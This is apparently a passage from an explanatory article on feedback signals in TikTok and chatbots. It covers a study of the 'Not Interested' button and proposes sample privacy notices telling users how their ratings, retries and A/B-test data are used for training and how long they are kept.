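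In a newer test, published in May 2026, Kaplan and colleagues studied TikTok's mobile app. They trained accounts to receive cooking videos, then copied the viewing histories to new accounts so they could compare different behaviors from the same starting point. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them and 16 percent for accounts that skipped them. For accounts that marked them "Not Interested", the share fell to 4.75 percent, about the level for an account with no history. In ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did.

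The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again and compared them with accounts that went on rejecting it. They called it a relapse if the first kind received significantly more of the topic:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse is not necessarily a fault, since people who watch cooking videos again may want more of them. It is a bigger problem for someone trying to give up gambling who watches a betting video in a weak moment. Kaplan and colleagues warn that real users are less persistent than the accounts in their study and may find the button disappointing even though its effect is measurable.

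These findings suggest more careful wording. "We won't show you this again" would be false on either platform. TikTok could write, "You'll probably see fewer videos like this. If you watch them again, we may show you more." YouTube might need to explain that its button mainly affects the homepage, though both YouTube studies are several years old and this may have changed.

Outsiders could not test a chatbot's training setting in this way. When Marta opts out, the shared model changes too little for her or anyone else to notice, so she can't tell whether the company respected her choice. An auditor would have to trace a sample of conversations from users who opted out and check that none had reached the training data.

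### Four sample notices

Suppose Marta's chatbot company writes notices that answer five questions about each signal: what it records, what other data is collected with it, whom it affects, how long the company keeps it, and how users can refuse. The settings and time limits in these notices are invented, and a real company would have to substitute its own.

The notice for a thumbs rating appears when she clicks the icon, before anything is sent:

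> Send this rating? We will save your thumbs-down with this whole conversation, including uploads. We may use them to train the chatbot for everyone. We keep them for two years, even if you delete the chat. "Report only" reports the problem without letting us use them for training. "Cancel" sends nothing.

A short label beside the icons, such as "Sends this chat to help train the chatbot", gives the main point to people who read nothing else. If Marta has already opted out of training, "Report only" should be the default. The company would then need her clear consent before making an exception to that setting.

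For a choice between two answers, the notice appears above them:

> Which answer would you rather rely on? We will save your choice, your question and both answers, but not the rest of the chat. We may use them to train the chatbot for everyone or to choose between two versions of it. We keep them for two years. You can press "Skip" to continue without choosing.

Marta did not ask for this comparison, so skipping it should be as easy as answering. Asking "Which do you prefer?" might lead her to choose the friendlier answer when the company wants to know which is more dependable. If the answers make sense only with earlier messages, the company will need to save those too and change the notice to say so.

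The retry notice appears the first time she uses the button and stays in her settings:

> When you press "Try again", we record the click with your question and both answers. We may treat it as a sign that the first answer was poor, and use it to train the chatbot for everyone. We keep these records for 90 days. You can stop this by turning off "Learn from my actions". "Try again" will still work.

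The last sentence is there because people may expect to lose a feature when they change a privacy setting, as happens with some connected apps when they turn off activity in Gemini.

The A/B test notice appears when she creates her account, and also stays in her settings:

> We sometimes give random groups of users different versions of the chatbot. During a test, we record your version, your ratings and retries, and how often you return, but not what you write. The results help us decide which version everyone gets. We delete your test record 30 days after the test. You can opt out by turning off "Take part in tests".

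This tells Marta that tests happen but not which one she is in, so she has little reason to change her behavior. It would not be enough for a sensitive test. If many people turn the setting off, the remaining users may no longer be typical, so the company should report how many have turned it off.

Some companies could not honestly write the final sentence of these notices. When *User Privacy and Large Language Models* appeared in September 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft offered ways to opt out of training on chats, while Google and Meta gave no clear way to do so. Google has since explained its setting much better. A company with no opt-out setting would have to write "You can't turn this off", which might encourage it to add one.

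### Where each fact belongs

Nobody will read five answers every time they press a button, so a company has to decide which facts people need at that moment and which can wait:

| Place | What it should contain | Why there |
|---|---|---|
| At the button | What it sends, whom it may affect, and how to cancel | These facts can change whether someone clicks |
| In settings | The actions the company learns from, how long it keeps each record, switches for refusing, and a list of ratings sent | People may want to check or change these later |
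| In a public report | Which signals trained each model, what finished tests compared, how many people opted out, and whether audits found mistakes | Researchers and regulators can compare these over time |

The explanation of how long the company keeps a rating should go in settings if the period is short or the same as for ordinary chats. If rating a conversation means the company will keep it for years after the user deletes it, users should be told before they click. The public report can omit the exact weights of the signals and leave them to a confidential audit.

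Implicit signals need a *standing notice*, one that users can find at any time and that isn't tied to a particular click. Users decide to send a judgment when they click a thumbs rating, but not when they leave, linger or keep talking. Continuing the chat is a signal in *CharacterFlywheel*, so a notice at the moment of action would have to appear with nearly every message, and it would come too late for a user who leaves.

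A standing notice is easy to forget, so the company should repeat it when something important changes, such as when it starts training on retries it had only counted before. A small "Learning from this chat" label that opens the relevant settings could remind users without interrupting them. The label should disappear when they turn learning off, or they will reasonably doubt that the setting works.

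Companies would also have to check whether people understand the notices. Usage logs can't show this, because a user who reads the notice and presses "Send" looks the same as one who ignores it. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Move Fast and Mend Things* that a product's usage data doesn't show worries about unauthorized data use, which is one reason they studied Reddit posts instead.

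Just after people rate an answer, a company could ask a random sample of them what they sent, whom it might affect and how they could take it back. If most of them think they sent only a thumbs-down, the company should rewrite the notice, even if everyone pressed "Send".
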